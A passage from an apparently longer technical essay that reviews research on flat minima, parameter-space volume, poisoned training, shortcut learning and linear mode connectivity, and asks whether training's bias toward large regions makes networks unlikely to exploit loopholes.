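Flatter minima have larger low-loss regions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes an explanation of generalisation that combines the volume hypothesis with the assumption that flat minima do better on new data.

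Volume depends on the product of the curvatures, so it is only loosely connected to their trace or to the largest eigenvalue. A minimum with curvatures 100 and 1 has the same volume as one with curvatures 10 and 10, although their traces are 101 and 20. In a real network, many curvatures are also nearly zero. *Entropy-SGD* (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a convolutional network with about 47,000 weights, about 94 per cent of the eigenvalues were within 0.0001 of zero, while the largest was almost 40. The nearly flat directions greatly increase the volume, but the largest eigenvalue doesn't measure them. The quadratic formula is also unreliable in these directions, since it gives an infinite width when λ is zero.

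### One function with two curvatures

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a layer by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number doesn't change the function the network computes.

Take the network f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁·x), with both weights positive. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared-error loss is

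L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function, relu(x). On this curve, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are w₂² and w₁², and the other two entries are 1.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Hessian, row by row | Eigenvalues | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | (0.01, 1), (1, 100) | 0 and 100.01 | 100.01 |

At (10, 0.1), the network multiplies any change in w₂ by 10, so raising w₂ by 0.01 increases the loss to 0.005. The same change at (1, 1) increases it to only 0.00005. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve.

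Dinh and colleagues proved that, at any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer where the Hessian is not zero, the weights can be rescaled to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. The function therefore does not determine the sharpness at a single point.

Measuring flatness by ordinary volume does not solve the problem. Consider the band where w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1, so that the loss is below 0.005. The band narrows as w₁ grows, but it never ends. The part with w₁ between 1 and 10 has an area of 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in w₁ adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region around any minimum of such a network also has infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so all such minima are equally flat by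 this measure.

### What a Gaussian prior assumes

A Gaussian prior makes the total finite by giving less weight to distant points. If w₁ and w₂ are independent standard Gaussians, the prior density is proportional to e^(−(w₁²+w₂²)/2). Up to a constant, the negative log density is half the squared distance from the origin, which is 1 nat at (1, 1) and about 50 nats at (10, 0.1), so the density at the second point is lower by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹.

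The whole band then has a prior probability of about 1.3 per cent, and about 89 per cent of that lies where w₁ is between 0.5 and 2. This total is a property of the function, up to the chosen tolerance, because it covers the whole length of the curve, so rescaling a trained network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) does not change it.

The total depends on the prior. If both weights have a standard deviation of 10, it falls to about 0.15 per cent. If instead w₁ has a standard deviation of 10 and w₂ has one of 0.1, the total stays at 1.3 per cent, but most of it is now near (10, 0.1). A Gaussian prior therefore assumes a typical size for the weights in each layer. When the prior is the initialization distribution, that assumption holds at the start of training, but long training can move the weights far from where they began.

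In this example, gradient descent with tiny steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. To end at (10, 0.1), it would have to start with w₁ close to 10 or larger, which almost never happens under the standard Gaussian. Larger steps add another restriction, because gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if its step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature there. This limit is 1 at (1, 1) and about 0.02 at (10, 0.1). Curvature can therefore influence where on the curve training stops, even though every point on the curve gives the same function.

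In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid, Valle Pérez and Louis (2021) rescaled a trained MNIST network by a factor of 5.9 and then continued training it. Its sharpness jumped and quickly fell again, and its function changed briefly before returning to almost what it had been. Points like those in Dinh and colleagues' construction therefore seem to be unusual in ordinary training, but they still show that a flatness measurement needs some control for the scale of the weights.

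### Measuring sharpness relative to the weights

Adaptive sharpness controls for rescaling by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, raising both weights by 1 per cent has the same effect on w₁w₂ everywhere on the curve. The matching version of the trace multiplies each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of the corresponding weight. This gives w₂²w₁² + w₁²w₂², which is 2 at both points.

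Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that adaptive sharpness is also unchanged by the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers. It can still fall towards zero along with the loss when a classifier's outputs are scaled up, so they also measured sharpness with the outputs scaled to a standard size.

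Even a flatness measure that is unaffected by rescaling does not measure volume. In the example, the adaptive trace is 2 along the whole curve, while the prior density varies by many powers of ten. The measure is also computed at a single point, so it cannot add up all the parameter settings that produce the same function.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, a training method designed to find flat regions. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. In the example, a move of 0.05 can raise the loss to about 0.125 from (10, 0.1) but only to about 0.0025 from (1, 1). SAM therefore favours (1, 1), although moving there does not improve accuracy.

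SAM often improves accuracy in real networks. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites gains on a range of tasks. It also cites a comparison of more than 40 measures, in which sharpness was among the best predictors of performance on new data. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that most evidence of this kind came from small image datasets.

### Does sharpness predict generalisation?

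Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks, including transformers. They ranked the networks in each group by sharpness and by test error, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, but its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. Another comparison covered 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best of these on ordinary test images, and the flatter networks consistently did worse on unusual images, such as sketches.

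Another test used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. They performed almost equally well on held-out examples from the same source, but on one set of sentences from a different source, their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04. Sharpness therefore did not help distinguish between solutions that looked equally good on ordinary test data, which it would have to do to support a safety argument.

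To check whether network or dataset size was responsible, they trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 per cent training error. For residual networks, sharpness tracked test error among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but not across different kinds of augmentation. For vision transformers, one version of the sharpness measure had a correlation of −0.68 with test error.

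The learning rate may partly explain why flatness can accompany good results in training from scratch and bad results in fine-tuning. In these experiments, higher learning rates tended to produce flatter networks. Higher rates can help a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can damage useful features from pretraining.

The best measure also depends on the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple linear model in which, with a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes and worst-case sharpness equals the largest size. With coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both measures equal 1. With (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), average-case sharpness is 2 and worst-case sharpness is 0.5, so the first model is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst case. Which model does better on new data depends on whether the true rule uses few inputs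 or many.

### Flat networks that memorise

More recent experiments also show that networks can generalise well at sharp minima. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better performance. In simple classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly. A minimum may therefore be sharp because the network has correctly learned a complex function.

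In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then, much later, abruptly starts to do well on new data. The networks were one- or two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97 and modulo 113. SAM alone produced much flatter networks, but they continued to memorise. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, led to generalisation. Adding SAM to weight decay reduced the number of epochs needed to generalise by a factor of up to four, although each SAM step requires two gradient calculations.

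A small model in the same paper shows how flatness can fail to distinguish a network that memorises from one that generalises. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. The memorising network uses one hidden unit for each training example. The generalising network can use four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. In both networks, exactly one unit responds to each training example. The output is as sensitive to that unit's weights in one network as in the other, so the Hessians have the same trace.

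For ten inputs, 100 training examples and the simplest choice of scale, Harwani's formulas give a trace of 12 for both networks. The squared weights add up to 9,200 in the memorising network and 16 in the generalising one. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the log density is therefore about 4,600 nats lower at the memorising point. The two solutions have the same flatness but different prior densities, although density at a point is not a measure of volume.

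Harwani limits the conclusion about weight size to one family of training methods, because another optimiser has produced networks that have much larger weights and still generalise. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely examined whether sharpness predicts generalisation for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models by training small added matrices.

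### When flatness can stand in for volume

Flatness can track volume well under controlled conditions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in the network with seven binary inputs. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, those with larger volumes generally had flatter minima. A constant function had both the flattest minimum and the largest volume.

They then compared flatness with estimated prior volume on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks that all fitted the training data but varied in test accuracy. With plain SGD, flatness correlated with accuracy, though much more loosely than volume did. For a fully connected network, switching to Adam broke the correlation with flatness but hardly affected the one with volume. The same happened on MNIST with Entropy-SGD, Chaudhari and colleagues' method for seeking wide valleys. When training continued after the network had fitted its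 data, its sharpness kept falling although its function and estimated volume stayed the same. The volume estimates came from the infinite-width Gaussian process, so the earlier caution about their absolute values applies here too.

Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, compared two measures of flatness over a finite distance around the weights. One is the share of nearby weight settings that make no more training errors than the original, a kind of local volume. The other is the average rise in training error when each weight is changed randomly in proportion to its size. The two could disagree if error were low in a few nearby regions and high in the rest, but they correlated strongly in the networks tested.

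Flatness is therefore most useful for comparing networks with the same architecture, optimiser and training time, and similar losses and weight sizes. It should be measured in many directions and over a finite distance, as in Huang and colleagues' estimates from radii, because the largest eigenvalue describes only the steepest direction. Even then, the measurement estimates the volume around one trained network, and a function that occupies a small volume there may occupy a much larger one elsewhere.

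## Networks trained to fit the data and fail the test

Comparing the volumes of good and bad solutions requires some bad solutions, which ordinary training seldom produces. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, trained two image networks from four initialization distributions, and every run did well on new images. To get bad networks, they added an "attack set" of deliberately mislabeled images to the training data. One small network learned to classify 512 MNIST images correctly, while the rest of the training images served as the attack set.

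The loss had much larger curvatures around the bad solutions. Wu and colleagues wanted to compare basins of attraction, but they considered basin volume too hard to estimate directly, so they used the product of the largest curvatures as a rough substitute. Huang and colleagues made bad networks in a similar way and estimated volumes from distances in weight space.

### The poisoned loss

Huang and colleagues trained networks to minimise

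(1 − β) × (average of −ln p over the training images) + β × (average of −ln(1 − p) over the poison images)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the right label. The poison images come from the same source as the training images, and β, the poison factor, is their share of each batch. If the network assigns the right label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 on a training image but about 2.30 on a poison image. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero by classifying the training images correctly and the poison images incorrectly.

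The main test used SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits that includes about 531,000 extra images that can serve as poison. A residual network reached 97.1 per cent accuracy on test images after ordinary training and 28.2 per cent after poisoned training. Both versions labelled every training image correctly, and they had the same architecture, initial weights and settings apart from β.

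Huang and colleagues also found bad solutions close to the path SGD takes. On a simpler task, classifying points arranged in a spiral, they saved the weights after every tenth epoch of ordinary training and started poisoned training from each saved point. Each time they found a nearby solution that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on the test, where chance is 50. The ordinary run went past all of these and ended at 98.5 per cent. Distance from the starting point therefore does not explain why SGD misses bad solutions, but their volume in parameter space still might.

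### From radii to volume

Huang and colleagues estimated the size of the low-loss region around each trained network as follows:

1. Choose a loss cutoff. They used 0.1.
2. Draw a random direction in weight space.
3. Move the weights in that direction until the loss reaches the cutoff, and record the distance r.
4. Repeat for many directions. They used 3,000.
5. Raise each r to the power n, where n is the number of weights, and average the results.
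6. Multiply the average by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

In two dimensions, this is πr² averaged over directions. For an ellipse that extends 1 unit from its centre along one axis and 10 along the other, the average of r² is 10, which gives the correct area of 10π. The method misses any part of the region that a straight line from the centre can't reach without leaving the region. Huang and colleagues also adjusted for the scale of the weights, because rescaling a network can change its radii without changing its function.

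On SVHN, the regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. Small differences in width compound across dimensions, so shrinking the radius by 1 per cent in each of a million directions cuts the volume by a factor of about 10⁴³⁶⁵.

The same arithmetic makes the SVHN result look less dramatic. Huang and colleagues report that the version of this network they trained on CIFAR-10 has 269,722 weights. With that many weights, a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume corresponds to a radius only about 9 per cent larger in every direction. A small systematic error in the radii could therefore produce an enormous error in the volume ratio.

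### Why typical estimates are far too low

The ellipse illustrates such an error. About four-fifths of directions give an r² below the true average of 10, and the median is only about 2. The few directions near the long axis raise the average to 10. A modest sample will include some of these directions in two dimensions, but almost never in a large network.

Suppose an ellipsoidal region extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, a random direction has nearly equal components along the short and long axes, and the short ones determine the distance r at which it leaves the region. Almost every direction gives r ≈ 1.41, but the correct volume depends on the geometric mean of the axis lengths, √10 ≈ 3.16. With 269,722 weights, the volume estimated from random directions is too low by about 95,000 orders of magnitude.

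The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many samples is correct. But that average depends on directions too rare to draw, so a larger sample hardly helps. Scherlis and Belrose conclude that the basic method will, with high probability, give a volume "millions of orders of magnitude too small". Each estimate is still a reliable lower bound, because large overestimates are very unlikely. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, the chance of overestimating by at least m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ.

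However, comparing lower bounds on two volumes is not a reliable way to compare the volumes themselves. A round region with a radius of 3.16 has the same volume as the uneven region above, but their estimated volumes would differ by about 95,000 orders of magnitude, more than nine times the minimum difference reported for SVHN. Huang and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture, so the errors may largely cancel. Still, a poisoned network's region could appear smaller partly because it is more uneven.

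Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They multiply each random direction by a matrix, called a preconditioner, that stretches it along the flat axes. This is equivalent to changing coordinates to make the region rounder. In the example, a suitable change of coordinates turns the region into a ball of radius 3.16, and every direction then gives the exact volume.

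For a real network, the ideal matrix depends on all the curvatures, which would take too much computation to find. Scherlis and Belrose instead used the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores for each weight. Since overestimates are so unlikely, they could judge a preconditioner by whether it gave a larger volume. In a test network with 4,810 weights, Adam's averages did much better than no preconditioner, while one based on the full matrix of curvatures hardly helped. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and could not fully explain it. They also say it is unclear how close their best estimates are to the true volumes.

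### Volume over the course of training

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without poison. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they measured the region around the trained network in which output probabilities differ from the trained network's by an average of at most 0.01 nats of Kullback-Leibler divergence. Networks in this region therefore behave almost identically, whereas networks in a low-loss region may agree only on the training data. They also measured the region's probability under the initialization distribution instead of its ordinary volume.

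At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the preconditioner. This was true on held-out images and on the clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. So the measurement could detect extra detail stored in a network without any example of the failure that the detail causes.

Earlier in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. This lasted until about 30,000 steps, roughly when its loss on held-out images began to diverge sharply from its loss on the poison images. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first slowed learning in general, and that the network began to memorize its exceptions only later. The volume of both networks tended to fall as they learned, so a small volume does not by itself indicate a bad solution. A half-trained network can have a larger volume than a well-trained one simply because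 it has learned less, so comparisons are informative only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

### When the better solution has the smaller region

Fan, Sandlund and Ko, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extended the poisoning experiments to subsets of 6,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3 per cent of the original training set noticeably shrank the region. On CIFAR-10, small amounts of poison did not shrink it for some random seeds. Fan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to numerical error and to the low accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks, which got only about half of the test images right even after training on the full dataset.

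In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues added correctly labelled images to the training set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is one solution to the task of learning those 60. Its test accuracy was 97.7 per cent, compared with 67.5 per cent for a network trained on only the 60. They measured the low-loss region around each network using only the loss on the 60 images, and the less accurate network had the larger region. The same happened on CIFAR-10 and in their other tasks when the training set was small.

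This agrees with the volume hypothesis, since training on 60 images finds the larger region and never the smaller one. But it also shows that large regions need not contain the best solutions. When the data constrain the weights only loosely, most of the volume can belong to poor solutions. Pakman and colleagues found something similar when they estimated how many of the weight settings that fit the data lie at each level of test accuracy. For their base network on MNIST, a typical setting that fitted 30 images labelled only 28.5 per cent of test images correctly. With 600 images, it labelled 75.0 per cent correctly, and the volume was more tightly concentrated around the typical accuracy.

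More data helps by shrinking the regions around poor solutions faster than those around good ones. When each version of the main MNIST network was measured on its own training set, the largest radius was roughly proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training images. Ten times as many images shorten the radius by about a third. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, this lowers the estimated volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude, even though the network becomes more accurate. Fan and colleagues report that wrongly labelled images shrink the region more than the same number of correctly labelled ones.

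With larger training sets, the spiral task and modular arithmetic were exceptions to the pattern. In both, the region that training found was sometimes smaller than the region around a network trained on more data, though the differences were no larger than the variation between random seeds. Fan and colleagues argue that many small regions of the same kind could together have more total volume than a single larger one. This is possible, but measuring one region at a time cannot test it.

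The number of regions also matters for the SVHN result. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 10,000 unseen digits, and nearly all of them are bad, so bad solutions could in principle be numerous enough to make up for each having a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude smaller than a good one. Estimates like those of Pakman and colleagues avoid this problem because they cover all the solutions together, but they have only been made for small networks with binary weights and a few hundred training images.

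Memorising can take up more volume than learning a rule. Fan and colleagues trained a network on modular arithmetic until it grokked, moving from memorised answers to good performance on new problems. The region around its weights shrank steadily throughout, while the training loss barely changed, so the memorising solution had the larger region.

### From memorising to exploiting

Poisoned networks provide the clearest evidence that some solutions are rare because they occupy little volume in parameter space. Whether this protects against loopholes depends on how closely a network that exploits a loophole resembles a poisoned one.

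A poisoned network must classify one group of images correctly and another incorrectly, although both come from the same source and nothing about the images separates them. With 10,000 images in each group, recording which images belong to which group takes about 20,000 bits. If volume falls as 2^(−K), as in the stylised calculation about schemers, this requirement alone reduces the volume by a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, and adding more images to both groups reduces it further.

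A loophole does not have to store anything of this kind. The rule that sorted stars and moons by their position takes the same number of bits for 100 training images as for a million. It also has no exceptions to store, because position gives the right answer on every training image.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of these cues was enough to predict the label. They tested the networks on images in which the cues no longer changed together. A fully connected network, a residual network and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer relied on it so heavily that they did no better than chance when the right answer depended on another cue.

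Scimeca and colleagues compared how much of weight space each cue occupies. They first trained networks to use the less popular cues, on images where only the chosen cue predicted the label. They then moved each network's weights away from its solution and retrained it. Networks that used colour returned to colour even from far away, while networks that used another cue increasingly switched to colour. In a second experiment, they found a path of near-zero loss from a colour network to an orientation network. Colour determined the labels almost all the way to the orientation end.

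These are rough indications of relative size, not volume estimates, because little can be inferred about volume in hundreds of thousands of dimensions from a distance or a single path. They are consistent with a measure of each cue's complexity. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest residual network that could learn each cue almost perfectly on the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while a network with more than 273,000 weights was not enough for orientation.

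If the designers of such a task wanted the network to recognise shapes, colour would be a loophole, and the evidence suggests that it would occupy more of weight space than the intended solution. If they wanted it to recognise colour, the same volumes would favour the intended solution, as in the two-weight example. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to rely on ethnicity before gender or age, so a network meant to estimate age could use ethnicity instead if the two were correlated in its training data.

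Local volume has limited use as a warning sign. Scherlis and Belrose hope their estimates will eventually help detect unwanted hidden behaviour, and an unusually small volume can expose a network that has stored thousands of arbitrary exceptions. But a network that sorts by colour would probably be simpler, and so have a larger volume, than one that had learned the intended shapes. A search for small volumes would then flag the wrong network.

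The poisoning results are therefore evidence that SGD is unlikely to find loopholes that work case by case, such as a network that has memorised the answers to particular checks and behaves arbitrarily elsewhere. Even for these loopholes, this depends on the intended solution occupying a large region of parameter space. Huang and colleagues constructed a task in which a simple circular boundary separated two groups of points but passed very close to many of them. SGD found irregular boundaries around individual points instead of the circle, because these left a wider margin.

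The evidence from cues suggests that volume makes the problem worse when the loophole is a shorter rule than the intended one. A longer loophole rule should have less volume than the intended solution, but the penalty depends on the rule's extra length and does not grow with the number of training examples. On the same stylised assumption, a rule that takes 100 more bits to specify has about 10³⁰ times less volume, which is a far smaller penalty than the one for 20,000 bits of stored exceptions.

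## Joining separately trained networks by straight lines in weight space

Estimates of local volume cover one region at a time, so they don't show whether two training runs end in the same region. Researchers can investigate this with less compute by blending the weights of two trained networks with the same architecture in varying proportions and checking whether the loss stays low all the way from one to the other.

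### The barrier between two networks

For two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂, the barrier is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

where the maximum is over all α between 0 and 1. It is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line exceeds a matching blend of the losses at the two ends. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero ("mode" here means a minimum that training finds).

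A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x as relu(x) + relu(−x). Swapping the two units gives a second weight setting for the same function. Halfway between the two settings, each unit's incoming weight is 0, the average of 1 and −1, so the network outputs 0 for every input. Suppose the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The loss is then 0 at both ends of the line and 0.5 in the middle, which is a barrier of 0.5 between two networks that compute the same function.

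A low barrier is evidence that two solutions share a low-loss region, but it gives no information about the region's volume, which has to be measured separately. In the earlier example of a line with two low-loss floors, the barrier between A and B would be the same if B's floor were 300 units long instead of 3.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used barriers to find out when during training a network's final region becomes fixed. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different batch order and different random alterations of the images. They measured the barrier in error rate instead of loss, and counted anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

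With k = 0, where the two copies share only their initial weights, only a small MNIST network passed the test. For the larger networks, the error on the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. But on CIFAR-10, copies of a 20-layer residual network stayed connected if they shared the first 2,000 steps, or 3 per cent of training, and copies of VGG-16, a convolutional network, needed only 1.5 per cent. Two ImageNet networks needed 16 and 20 per cent. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length training run after each split, and the barriers hardly changed.

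This is a problem for any account in which SGD samples regions by moving back and forth between them. Two copies of the residual network had about 61,000 steps in which they could have spread over all the available regions if SGD behaved like Langevin dynamics after mixing, but they ended in the same one. Volume can still affect which region SGD ends in, but only if large regions capture more of the paths that training takes in its first few thousand steps.

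### What reordering does to volume

The swap in the absolute-value network is an example of permutation symmetry, which means that reordering a hidden layer's units in any way leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three such layers and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a common image network.

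These factors usually cancel when comparing the volumes of two functions. Initialization draws every unit in a layer from the same distribution, so all the reordered copies of a region have the same prior probability. Suppose functions f and g each use 512 distinct units, and the regions around one copy of each have prior probabilities v_f and v_g. The copies of f then have a total probability of 512! × v_f and the copies of g have a total of 512! × v_g, so the ratio is still v_f/v_g.

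The cancellation fails when some units are interchangeable. Suppose that 100 of the units for f are dead, which means that they output zero on every input. Swapping dead units with each other leads back to the same region, so f has only 512!/100! separate copies, fewer than g by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁸. In return, the weights of a dead unit are much less constrained. Let t be the probability that a randomly drawn unit is close enough to one particular working unit, and q the probability that it is dead. If the units are independent, one region for f has probability t⁴¹²q¹⁰⁰ and one for g has t⁵¹². Once the copies are counted, the ratio of f's volume to g's is

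(q/t)¹⁰⁰ / 100!

which exceeds 1 whenever q is more than about 38 times t. A working unit may have hundreds of weights that need roughly the right values, so t is tiny and the function with dead units should easily win. Madhow and Wang's silent units gave small networks a large volume for the same reason. But a comparison of one region with one region would overstate f's advantage by 158 orders of magnitude. That is a large error in itself, though small next to the 10,000 orders of magnitude that Huang and colleagues reported for SVHN.

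Duplicate units also join the copies together. Two units with identical incoming weights act as one, and any part of the outgoing weight can move from one to the other without changing the function. A single spare unit is enough to swap two others. The spare first becomes a duplicate of the first unit and takes its outgoing weight. The first unit can then duplicate the second and take its outgoing weight, after which the second duplicates the spare and takes the outgoing weight it holds. The function stays the same throughout. According to Şimşek and colleagues, one extra unit per layer joins all the reordered minima of a minimal network into a single connected set. Multiplying the volume of the whole set by the number of orderings would then count the same weights many times.

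### Is there only one region?

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that, for wide enough networks, the hidden units of most SGD solutions can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains on the straight line between any two of these solutions.

There are too many orderings to try them all, so Entezari and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 networks, both barriers changed with width, depth and dataset in much the same way. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this would also happen if there were several kinds of solution with barriers between them.

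The theorem that accompanies the conjecture is also weak support. It covers only untrained, randomly initialized networks with one hidden layer. Its bound on the gap shrinks as h^(−1/(2d+4)), where h is the number of hidden units and d is the number of inputs. For MNIST's 784 inputs, halving the bound would take 2¹⁵⁷² times as many hidden units.

*Git Re-Basin* tested the conjecture more directly, with three ways of finding a good ordering of the units. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the training data. Weight matching pairs units with similar weights, without using the data. It goes through the layers repeatedly until no reordering brings the two networks closer, which took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 units. The third method learns an ordering that lowers the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the best results but required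 much more computation.

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier between residual networks of standard width, but the barrier fell to zero as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the networks. *BUMP* (2026) puts the required width at 16 to 32 times the standard. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67 per cent, and the merged network reached 51 per cent accuracy. Matching also failed early in training and for ConvNeXt, the family of the network whose local volume Scherlis and Belrose measured.

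A barrier that remains after reordering is hard to interpret, because a better ordering might exist and because averaging can itself create a barrier. *REPAIR* (2022) reports that units deep in an averaged network respond almost identically to every input, which harms the network even if the two original networks had learned similar things. However, *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports notable barriers between convolutional networks after reordering, and suggests that SGD with a large learning rate finds genuinely different solutions.

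Even if every pair can be connected, the solutions may not all fit into one region. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes stronger forms of the conjecture from a weak form, in which the ordering may depend on the pair, so the ordering that connects network A to B could differ from the one that connects A to C.

Ainsworth and colleagues also built two networks that no reordering of hidden units connects. The inputs are points in a square, labelled positive when x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Each network has two hidden layers of two units. One network checks x₂ in the first layer and x₁ in the second, and the other checks them in the opposite order. Both classify every point correctly, but all four possible orderings leave a barrier between them. Averaging the networks without reordering them cancels the first layer's weights to zero,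 so the output no longer depends on the input.

The two networks give identical outputs everywhere in the square, so one function can occupy several regions of weight space that are not reordered copies of each other. The counterexample does not refute the conjecture, because the conjecture concerns solutions that SGD finds, and Ainsworth and colleagues chose these weights by hand.

### Transformers

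Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow more kinds of weight changes than reordering that leave the output the same. Their layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers. Once the normalization layers are suitably converted, one can rotate this list as long as every layer's weights are rotated to match. Inside an attention head, which relates one part of the input to another, one can also multiply one weight matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the next.

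Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used this wider set of changes to find the first straight lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used gradient descent to adjust both networks at once and lower the loss along the line. They report barriers close to zero on Wikipedia text for language models with 160 million weights, and small barriers for models with billions of weights. For a large vision transformer, accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69 per cent along the whole line.

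These results make it more plausible that separate runs of a large model end in equivalent regions. However, the argument that reordering cancels does not automatically extend to rotations and invertible matrices, which form continuous families, so there is no finite number of copies to divide out. A rotation preserves the density of a Gaussian prior, but an invertible matrix can change the size of the weights and therefore their density, as rescaling does. The average loss on ordinary text could also be low despite a difference in behaviour that appears on only a few of the texts.

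### Text classifiers that take a shortcut

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for such a difference. They studied copies of the language model BERT that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of the last layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A network that only checks for shared words would judge that both follow.

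The five copies that did best on sentences designed to expose this shortcut were linearly connected to each other, and so were the five that did worst, but lines between the two groups tended to cross a barrier. The barrier appeared in the loss on ordinary held-out sentences as well as on the special ones. All the copies started from the same pretrained network, so a different order of hidden units is unlikely to explain it.

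Juneja and colleagues sorted all the copies into groups using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two networks. If the loss at five points along a line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the bump in the middle makes the gap 0.1. They computed the gaps using only ordinary sentences. A network's position relative to the two resulting groups predicted its accuracy on the special sentences much better than sharpness did. Distinct groups also appeared when the task was to recognise duplicate questions in a collection of about 400,000 pairs.

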